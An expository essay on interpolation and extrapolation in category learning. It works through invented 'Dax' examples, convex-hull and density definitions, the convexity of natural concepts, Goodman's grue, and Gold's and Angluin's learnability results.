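# Interpolation and extrapolation in concept learning: how far a category extends beyond its known examples

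## What counts as interpolation or extrapolation in learning a category?

Concept learning, or category learning, is working out from examples which things belong to a category. A child who has met a few dogs can call a new animal a dog, and a doctor who has seen hormone readings from healthy patients can judge whether a new reading is healthy. Judging a new item is interpolation if the item lies between the known members of the category, and extrapolation if it lies outside the region they span.

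In the 1940s, the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener used "extrapolation" for predicting the future of a random process from its past, and "interpolation" for estimating its value at a moment between two observations (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*). The meaning of "between" was clear because time has only one dimension. Members of a category usually differ in several ways at once, so researchers have to choose what counts as "between" them.

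Psychologists often distinguish concepts from categories. In *Categorization and Concepts*, Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho use "concept" for the idea in someone's mind and "category" for the set of things grouped under it. The difference matters little for the question of which items belong, so the two words can be used interchangeably there. The more important term is "extension", which means all the items that belong to the category, seen or unseen. A learner only ever observes a few of them.

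### Daxes of sizes 2, 3 and 5

"Dax" is an invented word, useful in experiments because participants have no prior beliefs about Daxes. In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) point out that a learner who has seen one tiny Dax and one small one cannot rule out large ones.

Suppose a learner can measure only size and has seen three Daxes, of sizes 2, 3 and 5. Is an object of size 4 a Dax? What about size 6, or size 50? The three known Daxes are positive examples. A negative example would be an object labeled "not a Dax", and the learner has none yet. A feature space represents each item as a point and each measured feature as a dimension, so with size as the only feature, the space is a line. The extension of "Dax" is a set of points on that line, including 2, 3 and 5, and the category's reach is how far that set goes beyond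 the known members. If Daxes can be as large as size 8, the category reaches three units past the largest one seen.

Accepting size 4 feels safe, size 6 less so, and size 50 rash. Yet the three examples alone justify none of these reactions, because very different candidates for the extension fit them perfectly:

| Candidate for the extension | Size 4 | Size 6 | Size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes from 2 to 5 | member | not a member | not a member |
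| Every size up to 10 | member | member | not a member |
| Every size whatever | member | member | member |
| Prime numbers only | not a member | not a member | not a member |

The last row fits every observation, although it looks strange. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one row to another. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980, which Gordon and desJardins quote: bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. A learner with no bias could only repeat that 2, 3 and 5 are Daxes. In machine learning, the designer often supplies the bias. *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (Fujisawa and Kanai, 2022) describes a trade-off in which a built-in bias that suits one task more closely tends to be less useful for others.

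### Three definitions of "between the examples"

Fujisawa and Kanai also observe that extrapolation has no settled mathematical definition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) reports finding no definition of interpolation or extrapolation in the machine-learning literature and supplies its own. At least three definitions are in use.

The simplest definition treats each feature separately. A new item counts as interpolation if its value on every feature falls between the smallest and largest known values. The known Daxes range in size from 2 to 5, so size 4 is interpolation and sizes 6 and 50 are extrapolation. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) uses this definition to test methods that recover the equation of a surface from sampled points. The methods fit their equations to inputs between -5 and 5 on each axis and are then tested on inputs between -10 and -5 or between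 5 and 10. Methods that did well inside the original range often did much worse outside it.

A second definition uses the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the examples and every straight line between its points. Balestriero and colleagues count an item as interpolation when it lies inside the hull or on its boundary. In symbols, an item *x* lies in the hull of the examples *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ if there are weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, such that

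*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Size 4 is inside the hull because it is half of 3 plus half of 5. Size 6 is outside because no weighted average of 2, 3 and 5 can exceed 5. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, point out that a computer can run this check quickly as a linear program, even when listing all the faces of the hull would be impractical. With a single feature, the hull and the range are the same interval, so the two definitions always agree.

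The third definition is based on how densely the examples are packed. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) describes one version for models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure. It places a bell-shaped bump on every known example, adds the bumps together, and treats any place where the total exceeds a threshold as covered. For the Daxes, if each bump has a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the total at size 4 is 1.35, which is higher than the 1.15 at size 5, where there is an actual Dax. At size 6 it is 0.62. If the standard deviation is 0.3 instead, the total at size 4 falls to 0.008, against 1.00 at size 5, and size 4 becomes a gap in the data. Three examples are too few to determine which width is right, so the researcher has to pick one.

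*Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) also takes this third approach, sorting its test items into interpolation and extrapolation by estimated density. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) combines density with hulls by finding clusters in the data and drawing a separate hull around each one. If the Daxes of sizes 2 and 3 formed one cluster and the Dax of size 5 another, size 4 would fall outside both hulls.

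### One item, two verdicts

With two features the definitions come apart even without any fiddling with widths. Let the learner weigh the Daxes as well. The one of size 2 weighs 2, the one of size 3 weighs 4, and the one of size 5 weighs 5. Then thirty more Daxes turn up, ten around each of the first three and none farther than 0.1 from it in the feature space. Say that a place is dense if at least ten known Daxes lie within half a unit of it. Three new objects arrive:

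| New object | Range on each feature | Convex hull | Dense region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size 4, weight 3 | interpolation | extrapolation | extrapolation |
| Size 4, weight 4 | interpolation | interpolation | extrapolation |
| Size 5.2, weight 5.2 | extrapolation | extrapolation | interpolation |

The object of size 4 and weight 3 has an unremarkable size and weight, but the combination is new. Every known Dax, and any mixture of known Daxes, has a weight number about equal to its size number or higher, while this object's weight number is well below its size number. The object of size 4 and weight 4 is in the hull because it lies on the straight line from the first Dax to the third, but its nearest known neighbor is about 0.9 away. The last object is slightly larger and heavier than any known Dax, but eleven known Daxes are within 0.4 of it.

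Sahigara and colleagues list these same weaknesses for chemical data. Separate ranges miss correlations between features, and neither the ranges nor the hull can reveal an empty region in the middle. *Everything all at once* (2025), on the health effects of exposure to several pollutants together, acknowledges that parts of the hull may have little or no data, but uses the hull because analysts find interpolation into those parts easier to accept than extrapolation. Barbiero and colleagues note that a model may well do better on a point just outside the hull but close to known examples than on a point in a sparse part of its interior, although they expect points outside to be harder in most practical cases. Density looks like a better guide than the hull for predicting which guesses will be wrong, but it requires someone to choose a width and a threshold. The hull needs neither, but with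 hundreds of features almost no new item falls inside it.

All three definitions also depend on the feature space. If we replace weight with "weight minus size", we lose no information, but the earlier object of size 4 and weight 3 now scores -1 on the new feature, while the known Daxes score close to 0 or close to 1. The object therefore lies outside their range as well as their hull. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologist Gary Marcus that illustrates a similar point. Marcus trained a small neural network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It handled nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones, which Marcus considered to lie outside the training set. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8. In binary, however, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so a learner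 trained on the binary digits of even numbers has never seen a 1 in the last position.

Curved data raise the same difficulty for the hull. The tip of a clock's hour hand at two o'clock is not on the straight line between its positions at one and three, so it lies outside their hull. Measured by angle, however, it is exactly halfway between them. Freeborn reports that some researchers want to judge interpolation along the curved surface on which natural data lie, while others want to judge it by the hull. Freeborn thinks both are probably right, each about a different space. That seems correct, so the statement "the model is extrapolating" is incomplete unless it specifies the features and the region.

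Extrapolation also comes in degrees, so the label alone is not very informative. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) expresses an item's distance from the hull as a share of the hull's diameter. For the three original Daxes, known by size alone, the diameter is 3. Sizes 6 and 50 both count as extrapolation, but size 6 lies a third of a diameter outside the hull and size 50 lies fifteen diameters outside.

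Two other uses of these words can cause confusion. In much of the theory of deep learning, a model "interpolates" when it fits every training example exactly. Yousefzadeh and Mollick warn against confusing this sense with the one based on where new items lie. If the training examples have sizes 2, 3 and 5, a rule that labels them all correctly interpolates in the fitting sense, however it labels size 50. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, classifies a task as interpolation if the predictions turn out to be accurate and as extrapolation if they don't. Models then fail at extrapolation by definition, so the term can't be used to predict where they will fail.

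### Whether an item belongs, and where belonging stops

Deciding whether a particular object is a Dax is a different problem from deciding where the category ends. A learner can judge individual objects well and still know nothing about the category's limit.

Suppose the learner's only bias is that Daxes fill an unbroken range of sizes. Every such range that contains the examples 2, 3 and 5 also contains 4, 2.7 and 4.99. The learner can therefore classify infinitely many objects it has never seen, all correctly if its bias is right. But it can't determine the largest possible Dax, because the range from 2 to 5 fits the examples and so does the range from 1 to 1,000. For the same reason, it can't determine whether objects of size 6 or 50 are Daxes.

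A single negative example would rule out many sizes. If an object of size 9 is not a Dax, then neither is one of size 50, because an unbroken range from 5 to 50 would include 9. The upper limit must then lie between 5 and 9, so an object of size 6 may or may not be a Dax.

A learner can also classify every object and still not know where the category stops. Suppose the objects of sizes 9, 10 and 11 are Wugs, a second invented category, and the learner gives each new object the label of the known objects it most resembles. The learner will then call size 6 a Dax and size 50 a Wug. But size 50 is far from any known Wug, and it gets that label only because the learner had to choose between two. Hendrickson and colleagues distinguish deciding "Dax or Wug?" from deciding "Dax or not?" after seeing only Daxes, and their experiments show that people treat the two tasks differently. Finding the line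 between Daxes and Wugs does not establish how far Daxes would extend if there were no Wugs.

Depending on the task, a learner may need only to judge individual cases or may need to find where the category ends. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, use the examples of a doctor judging healthy hormone levels and a robin judging which worms are good to eat. They treat these as the same problem in principle, although the doctor reasons deliberately and the robin does not. A robin can judge one worm at a time, and may do well to avoid unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a doctor with one patient, whose reading lies between those of healthy people, needs to judge only that reading. But a doctor who has to print the limits of the healthy range on a laboratory form needs to know where healthy levels end.

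### The same problem in machine learning

Engineers train a model on a finite sample and then run it on any inputs it receives. Freeborn describes a network trained to recognize cats as having learned a boundary between "cat" and "not a cat" in the space of all possible images. This boundary assigns a label to every point in the space, including points far from any training picture. The network therefore labels its equivalent of size 50 as readily as its equivalent of size 4. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that a network performs the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so its answers are equally fluent in both cases. A user may not be able to tell from the form of an answer whether the input was familiar. Yousefzadeh and Mollick mention an object recognizer that labels a liver scan as a truck with complete confidence.

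The choice of definition affects what researchers conclude from their tests. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) tested models on more than 700 tasks designed to be unlike the training data. For each task, they withheld a whole group of materials, such as all those with a given element or crystal symmetry, trained the models on the rest, and tested them on the missing group. When they left out a single element in one large database and predicted the energy of forming each material, a graph neural network explained over 95 percent of the variation in 85 percent of the tasks. A much simpler model built from decision trees did so in 68 percent.

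Li and colleagues examined where the withheld materials lay in the feature space and found that most tasks called for interpolation, because their items fell in regions that the training data covered well. One reason is that describing an element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table can place an unseen element between familiar ones, much as size 4 lies between sizes 3 and 5. A language model that received each element only as a symbol was not given these properties, and it did worst on most of the tasks that left out one element. The tasks on which models did poorly, including those that left out hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, contained mainly items outside the covered region. On the hard tasks, more training data or longer training brought little improvement and sometimes made the predictions worse.

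## When does interpolating between known members give the right answer?

Water is not liquid at -20 or at 120 degrees Celsius, but it is liquid at 50. An item can therefore lie between two members of a category and still not belong. Convexity rules this out: a category is convex if everything that lies between any two of its members is also a member. In symbols, which Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, take from the standard theory, a category *C* is convex if *tx* + (1 − *t*)*y* belongs to *C* whenever *x* and *y* do and *t* is between 0 and 1. The basic result about interpolation follows:

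If *C* is convex and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are members, then every item in their convex hull is a member.

For two examples, this is the definition. Suppose it holds for *n* − 1 examples, and take an item *x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ in the hull, with *w*ₙ less than 1. Let *y* = (*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ₋₁*x*ₙ₋₁)/(1 − *w*ₙ). The weights in *y* add up to 1, so *y* is a member. Since *x* = (1 − *w*ₙ)*y* + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ lies on the line between *y* and *x*ₙ, *x* is a member too.

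Conversely, if a category is not convex, some pair of members has a non-member between them, and a learner who sees that pair and assumes everything between them belongs to the category will be wrong. The result also depends on correct labels. If someone wrongly calls an object of size 50 a Dax, the hull expands to include every size from 2 to 50.

### Are natural concepts convex?

Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, proposed that natural concepts are convex regions in a "conceptual space", a feature space where items that people find similar lie close together. Tětková and colleagues quote a description of natural concepts as, roughly, those that many languages have words for and that people acquire without much instruction. If Gärdenfors is right, anything that lies between two members of a natural concept is also a member, so interpolation is sound for a large share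 of everyday categories.

One argument for the thesis starts from prototypes, the most typical members of categories. Suppose a learner remembers one prototype per category and assigns each new item to the nearest. An item *x* is at least as close to prototype *p* as to prototype *q* when

‖*x* − *p*‖² ≤ ‖*x* − *q*‖², which simplifies to 2(*q* − *p*)·*x* ≤ ‖*q*‖² − ‖*p*‖².

The squared terms in *x* cancel, so the boundary between the two categories is flat and each side of it is convex. With more prototypes, a category consists of the items on its prototype's side of every such boundary, and it is still convex because any overlap of convex regions is convex. The scheme also saves memory, because the learner has to remember only the prototypes. Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, develop this idea of economy and identify natural concepts with the cells of an optimally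 designed similarity space. Jäger, in *Convex Meanings and Evolutionary Stability*, derives convex word meanings from the way language use evolves.

Hernández-Conde (2016), in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that prototypes guarantee only that a category is star-shaped, meaning that everything between a member and the prototype is also a member. A plus sign with its prototype at the center is star-shaped, but the point halfway between the tips of two neighboring arms is outside it. In a star-shaped category, a learner can safely interpolate between a member and the prototype, but not between two arbitrary members.

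The derivation above also needs ordinary straight-line distance. A more general formula for the distance between items *a* and *b* is (Σ|*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*), where *p* here is a number we choose. Setting *p* to 2 gives straight-line distance, and setting it to 1 gives "city-block" distance, which adds up the differences on each feature. Let the typical Dax have size 1 and weight 1, and the typical Wug size 3 and weight 2. By city-block distance, an object of size 1.4 and weight 4 is closer to the Dax (3.4 against 3.6), and so is one of size 2.4 and weight 1 (1.4 against 1.6). But the object halfway between them, of size 1.9 and weight 2.5, is closer to the Wug (1.6 against 2.4). Hernández-Conde cites a 1972 experiment in which a *p* of 1.7 best fitted people's judgments, which is near 2 but still allows regions that are not convex. The same objection applies to a related paper by Jäger,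 which assumes straight-line distance.

Even with straight-line distance, interpolation can fail if some categories count for more than others. Suppose a child has seen hundreds of dogs and two foxes, and multiplies the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples seen. The factor is about 1 for dogs and 1.5 for foxes. If the dog prototype is at 0 and the fox prototype is at 1, the fox category covers 0.6 to 3, and everything beyond 3 counts as a dog again. Hernández-Conde offers this weighting as a possibility, and Gärdenfors replies in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* that he knows of no psychological data that support it.

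Hernández-Conde also points to swans, which are black or white with nothing in between. Gärdenfors answers that color does not help determine what a swan is, and that people would call a yellow bird a swan if it were like one in every other way. On this view a gray bird could be a swan too, so interpolating between black and white would give the right answer. But a learner who has seen only black and white swans would already have to know that color is irrelevant.

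Gärdenfors's main reply is that he meant convexity as a prediction that experiments could refute, not as a requirement. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it is less useful to a learner. A category can have a prototype without being convex, and much of the evidence for convexity comes from perception, especially color. A learner who assumes that an unfamiliar category is convex therefore needs separate support for that assumption.

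Neural networks seem to tend somewhat toward convex categories. Tětková and colleagues examined networks trained on images, movement recordings, speech, text and pictures of blood cells. They took pairs of inputs that a network put in the same class, picked ten evenly spaced points on the line between the two internal representations, and fed those points through the remaining layers. In every domain, convexity was well above what random labels would give. Classes that were more convex before the network's final training on labeled data tended to have higher accuracy afterwards, although the correlation was only 0.24. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, also links the model's visual concepts to Gärdenfors's convex regions. Because Tětková and colleagues used each network's own labels, their results show that networks tend to give the points between members of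 a class the same label, but not that this label is correct.

### Gaps, rings and exceptions

Interpolation fails for "temperatures at which water is not liquid" because the category joins two separate ranges. At ordinary pressure, water is ice below 0 degrees and steam above 100. Each range is convex, but the two together are not. A learner who knows the members at -20 and 120 and fills in everything between them will be wrong for 100 of the 140 degrees. As Tětková and colleagues note, combining convex categories with "and" always gives a convex category, while combining them with "or" may not. For example, a fare discount for passengers under 16 or over 65 covers ages 10 and 70, but not 40. Negation can cause the same problem, since "liquid" is a convex category of temperatures and "not liquid" isn't.

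Interpolation can give the wrong answer even when a category is all in one piece, if it has a hole in it. For example, the area between three and five kilometers from an airport forms a ring. A home four kilometers north of the airport and another four kilometers south are both in the ring, but the point halfway between them is the airport itself, which is outside it.

Exceptions also break convexity, but they usually cause fewer errors. Among the years divisible by four, 1896 and 1904 were leap years, but 1900 was not. A learner who interpolates across 1900 gets only that year wrong. Other gaps cause no errors. The abstract of a talk, *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, discusses the concept "child" as a region of ages and heights. A convex region may include one-year-olds who are 1.50 meters tall, but no such children exist, so a learner will never have to classify one.

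### Changing the features

The numbers with an absolute value of at least 1 are not a convex category, since -2 and 2 belong and 0 does not. If the learner records *x*² instead of *x*, the category becomes "all values from 1 upward", which is convex. Both -2 and 2 now have the value 4, and 0 is no longer between them.

The same trick works for water. If the feature is the square of the temperature's distance from 50 degrees, then -20 and 120 both score 4,900, 50 scores 0, and water is not liquid wherever the score is above 2,500. But choosing 50 as the reference point required knowing where water is liquid. In the extreme case, a feature that equals 1 for members and 0 for everything else makes any category convex, but it is useless to someone who doesn't yet know the members. So a category's convexity in some feature space means little by itself. The learner needs a reason, independent of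 the answer, to expect convexity in the space it uses.

Tětková and colleagues point out that shifting, rescaling or rotating the space preserves convexity, so it doesn't matter whether a thermometer shows Celsius or Fahrenheit. Taking logarithms of the features, however, can make a convex category non-convex. Suppose an object is a Dax if its size and weight add up to at least 10. This category is convex, and the objects (1, 9) and (9, 1) are both members, as is their midpoint (5, 5). On logarithmic scales, their midpoint is (3, 3), which adds up to only 6. A learner who thinks in ratios rather than differences would therefore interpolate to a non-member.

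The features people use may also shift during learning. Son, Walther and Mack (2024), in *Brief category learning distorts perceptual space for complex scenes*, describe how learning categories moves mental representations away from the category boundary and toward the prototypes.

### People learning circles and scenes

In *Do People Know More Than Exemplar Models Would Predict?*, Glass and Kurtz (2024) taught participants two categories whose members lay on concentric circles in a feature space. The hull of the outer circle contains the whole inner circle, so a learner who assigned everything in that hull to the outer category would wrongly include every member of the inner one.

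Interpolating only between neighboring examples works better, provided there are enough examples. Suppose the outer circle has radius 2 and the inner one radius 1. With three evenly spaced examples on the outer circle, the midpoint between two neighbors is on the inner circle. With twelve, it is 1.93 from the center, close to the outer circle. An exemplar model, which classifies an item by its summed similarity to stored examples, can use such closely spaced neighbors without representing the whole circle.

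Glass and Kurtz gave participants new items matched for similarity, to separate knowledge of individual examples from knowledge of the overall shape. They present the work as a challenge to exemplar models. The published abstract gives no scores, so it is unclear how large the difference was or how many people learned the overall shape. *Local versus global coherence in the generalization of category training* describes evidence that people generalize both from individual examples and from the overall shape, including in layouts where categories alternate.

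Rahman, Newton and Wammes (2026) tested interpolation and extrapolation separately with more realistic material in *Gist-first Learning Facilitates Category Abstraction Across GAN-generated Scene Space*. They used a generative adversarial network, a type of neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, to create indoor scenes such as kitchens from a flat plane in the network's space of possible pictures. Participants sorted scenes from the innermost part of the plane into categories and received feedback. A "hard" group saw disproportionately many scenes near the category boundary, and an "easy" group saw fewer. The researchers then tested both groups on untrained scenes from the inner region (interpolation), from outside it (extrapolation), and from a parallel plane elsewhere in the space.

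The easy group did better during training, even on the hardest scenes, although the hard group had three times as much experience with them. It also generalized better on the extrapolation and parallel-plane tests, but not on interpolation. Testing only interpolation would have missed the advantage of the easier training, so success at interpolation is weak evidence of how a learner will extrapolate.

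### An interpolation test with a shortcut

A low score on withheld in-between values can also have little to do with interpolation. In *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) trained small neural networks on visual analogies. Each puzzle began with three pictures that followed a relation, such as a steady progression in the number of shapes. The network then saw two more pictures, often varying in another attribute such as line color, and chose which of four candidates completed them by the same relation. To test interpolation, the researchers withheld values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 of each attribute's ten values from training, although value 1 lies just below the trained range of 2 to 10.

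The researchers varied how they picked the wrong answers. In normal training, these were random values of the right attribute. In contrasting training, every wrong answer completed the last row by some relation, just not the one in the first row. The test came in both versions too, and guessing would score 25 percent:

| Wrong answers in training | Test with contrasting wrong answers | Test with random wrong answers |
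|---|---|---|
| Random | 45% | 89% |
| Contrasting | 93% | 65% |
| Both kinds | 89% | 87% |

When the wrong answers are chosen at random, a network can find the right one without using the first row. If the last row shows two shapes and then four, a picture with six shapes continues a progression, while three randomly chosen pictures usually fit no relation. The network can then pick the only candidate that does fit one. Hill and colleagues confirmed this by hiding the first row. After long normal training, a network that saw only the last row and the candidates still reached 97 percent accuracy, compared with 32 percent after contrasting training.

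The normally trained network scored 89 percent on withheld values as long as the shortcut worked, so the values were not the main obstacle. It scored 45 percent on contrasting questions because it had learned the wrong concept. The contrasting wrong answers during training were negative examples that ruled out "fits some relation" and left "fits the same relation". Extrapolation remained harder even with contrasting training. When Hill and colleagues withheld values 6 to 10 instead, the network with contrasting training scored 62 percent on contrasting questions, against 43 percent with normal training.

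Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, raised the 62 percent to 74.2 percent by adjusting the internal values that the network compares. For each part of a puzzle, their method subtracts the average of these values and divides by their spread. Applied directly to sizes, this would give 2, 3 and 5 the same values as 20, 30 and 50, so puzzles about unfamiliar large objects would look like familiar ones. On their own set of puzzles, accuracy still fell from 99.1 percent in the trained region to 77.0 percent in the next region and 61.6 percent in the farthest. Without the adjustment, it fell from 94.8 percent to 23.9 and then 16.7 percent.

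Later researchers encountered the shortcut again. *VASR* (2022), a set of analogies between photographs, reports that leading models of the time could solve puzzles when the wrong answers were random but struggled when they were chosen more carefully. In *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) avoided the RAVEN puzzles because the way their makers generated answers allowed a shortcut. Their network scored 95.9 percent on a corrected version, but between 59.4 and 80.3 percent when the test puzzles differed in structure from the training puzzles on a single attribute, such as color or size. *VisAnalog* (2026) checks for shortcuts by replacing the picture a question is about with an earlier one from the puzzle and testing whether models can still answer.

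### When to trust an interpolation

If a category is convex in the features a learner uses, everything on the line between two correctly labeled members is also a member, however far apart they are. If it isn't convex, the spacing of the examples matters. If the category consists of convex pieces separated by gaps at least *g* wide, any two members less than *g* apart belong to the same piece, so everything between them is a member. For example, water is not liquid below 0°C or above 100°C, so *g* is 100 degrees for the category of temperatures at which it isn't liquid. A learner can fill in between -20 and -5 but not between -20 and 120. A ring can't be divided into separated convex pieces, but interpolating between closely spaced examples produces only small errors near its edge.

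However, a learner seldom knows *g*, and both *g* and convexity depend on the features. The learner can place some trust in features that came from outside the problem, for instance from a known physical law or from success on similar categories, but little in features that someone adjusted until the known examples fitted. If the learner can check one more item, the midpoint between two distant members is a good choice. If the midpoint is not a member, the category isn't convex in those features. If it is, there may still be smaller gaps on either side, and the learner can test the midpoint of each half next.

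## Can examples alone settle how far a category extends?

Testing midpoints can show whether a category has gaps, but not how far it extends past its outermost known members. The learner from the earlier example assumes that Daxes span an unbroken range of sizes, and it has seen Daxes of sizes 2, 3 and 5 and a non-Dax of size 9. In the early 1980s Tom Mitchell introduced a way to track which extensions such a learner must still consider possible. Each candidate extension is a hypothesis, and the version space is the set of all hypotheses that fit the examples. The learner starts with every hypothesis it allows and crosses out those that an example contradicts.

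The narrowest range consistent with the examples is 2 to 5, and the widest extends up to but does not include 9. All the remaining ranges include size 4 and exclude size 10. Each size between 5 and 9 falls inside some of these ranges and outside others, so the examples don't settle whether it belongs to the category.

A thousand more Daxes between sizes 2 and 5 would not change how far the category could extend. A Dax of size 7 would raise the lowest possible upper limit to 7, and a non-Dax of size 8 would lower the highest possible one to 8. Positive examples can show that a category extends at least to a certain point, but only a negative example can set an upper limit.

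The learner could decide by going with the majority of the remaining hypotheses. But there are infinitely many of them, so the learner has to choose how to count them, and the examples don't determine that choice. If the possible upper limits are spread evenly between 5 and 9, an object of size 6.9 is a Dax under 52.5 percent of them. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it is a Dax under only 45 percent.

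The learner can be sure that even size 4 belongs to the category only because it assumed an unbroken range. Suppose instead that Daxes come in whole sizes from 1 to 10 and that any collection of sizes might be the extension. The four examples leave six sizes unlabeled, so 64 collections still fit. Exactly half of these include size 4, and the same is true of each of the other five unlabeled sizes. A learner that rules nothing out in advance therefore learns nothing about unseen items.

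### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar conclusion in the 1940s and 1950s with an argument about emeralds. Choose a future date, say January 1, 2036. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Every emerald that anyone has observed is green.
2. All these observations came before 2036, so every observed emerald is also grue.
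3. If all observed emeralds have some property, this supports the claim that all emeralds have it, whatever the property is.
4. The observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally.
5. But an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2037 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

So the same evidence supports two predictions that can't both be true. Premise 1 is an observation, and premise 2 follows from the definition. Goodman rejected premise 3. Only some properties are "projectible", meaning that observed cases are evidence about unobserved ones. The difficulty is in determining which properties are projectible.

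One objection to "grue" is that it is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colors. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2036, and bleen otherwise", so to that person "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. The philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed to a difference that this reply doesn't remove: we can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but we can't tell whether it is grue. That seems a good reason to prefer "green", but nobody could find it by examining more emeralds.

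Goodman's own solution was that some predicates are entrenched. People have made many successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue", so they should go on using "green". Entrenchment would also explain why a learner should prefer "Daxes are the objects up to some size" to "Daxes are the objects of prime size". But it gives less help in choosing the size limit, because "up to size 6" and "up to size 8" are equally ordinary descriptions.

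Grue is a case of extrapolation. If the date of observation is one of the features, every known emerald lies before 2036, and the one from 2037 lies outside their range. The two hypotheses agree on all the known emeralds but disagree beyond that range, just as two functions can agree throughout a neural network's training range and diverge outside it. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias to predict anything about the later emerald. Goodman's argument implies that fitting the examples can't make one bias better than another, but it doesn't imply that all biases are equally good.

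### What endless examples can't settle

All this concerns a learner with finitely many examples. In 1967, E. Mark Gold examined whether a learner that keeps seeing new members forever, and can revise its guesses, would eventually find the extension. Gold studied languages, defined as sets of sentences, but the result holds for sets of anything that can be listed.

In the model, as Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains it, the learner receives an endless stream of members of an unknown set. Every member turns up at least once, in any order and with repeats allowed, and no non-member ever does. After each item the learner guesses what the set is. It identifies the set if, from some point on, it always guesses correctly, and it doesn't have to know when it has reached that point. Gold's theorem, in the form given by Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles in their 2007 survey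 of learning from positive examples, is:

No learner can identify every set in a family that contains all finite sets and at least one infinite set.

For any given learner, the proof constructs a stream of examples that defeats it. Suppose Daxes come in whole-number sizes starting at 1, either up to some largest size or without limit. The family contains all these sets if its infinite set is the whole numbers. We show the learner size 1 repeatedly until it guesses "only size 1". Then we add size 2 and repeat sizes 1 and 2 until it guesses "sizes 1 and 2". Then we add size 3, and so on.

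The learner may get stuck at some stage, say with sizes 1 to 7, and never guess that set. We then keep showing it those seven sizes forever, and it fails to identify "sizes 1 to 7". Or it may pass every stage. Then it has seen every whole number, so the stream is a correct one for "every size", but the learner has guessed a finite set infinitely many times and never settled on "every size". Either way, it fails to identify a set in the family.

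A "learner" here is any rule for turning examples into guesses. Johnson corrects several cognitive scientists who thought the theorem applied only to unbiased learners, or to learners that test every possible grammar. It also applies to learners with strong preferences. A learner that always guesses the smallest set that fits the examples will identify every finite set but fail on the infinite one, while a learner that always guesses "every size" will be right only about the infinite set. Changing the preference changes which sets the learner gets wrong, but it will still get some wrong unless the family of sets changes too.

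Presenting the examples at random instead of in a hostile order doesn't make such a family learnable if the learner doesn't know how likely each member is to turn up. Dana Angluin showed this in 1988 (reported in Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024, *On the Limits of Language Generation*). Negative examples would help. If the stream also contained labeled non-Daxes, the learner could guess "every size" until the first one appeared, and after that "every size below the smallest non-Dax so far". For the family in the proof, this guess is eventually right.

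### When positive examples are enough

Angluin had already worked out in 1980 which families a learner can identify from members alone. Each set *L* in the family needs a "telltale", a finite set *T* of its members such that no other set in the family contains *T* and lies wholly inside *L*. In symbols, for every set *L*′ in the family,

if *T* ⊆ *L*′ ⊆ *L*, then *L*′ = *L*.

To see why a learner needs telltales, suppose *L* has none and the learner has settled on *L* after finitely many examples. Those examples also belong to a smaller set *L*′ in the family. If *L*′ is the true set, every later example will also belong to *L*, so no example will ever contradict the wrong guess. Lange and colleagues make the general point that positive examples can't show that a guess is too large.

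If the family has telltales and a program can list the elements of each one, the learner can go through the candidates in order. It guesses the first candidate that contains all the examples so far and whose telltale elements listed so far have all appeared among them. Once a candidate's full telltale has appeared, the true set can't be a smaller set inside that candidate.

The single size *n* is a telltale for "whole sizes from 1 to *n*". A learner that knows Daxes have some largest size can therefore identify the right set, although it will never know that it has already seen the largest. "Every whole size" has no telltale, because any finite collection of sizes has a largest member *m*, and "sizes 1 to *m*" contains them all. Adding "every whole size" to the family therefore makes identification impossible.

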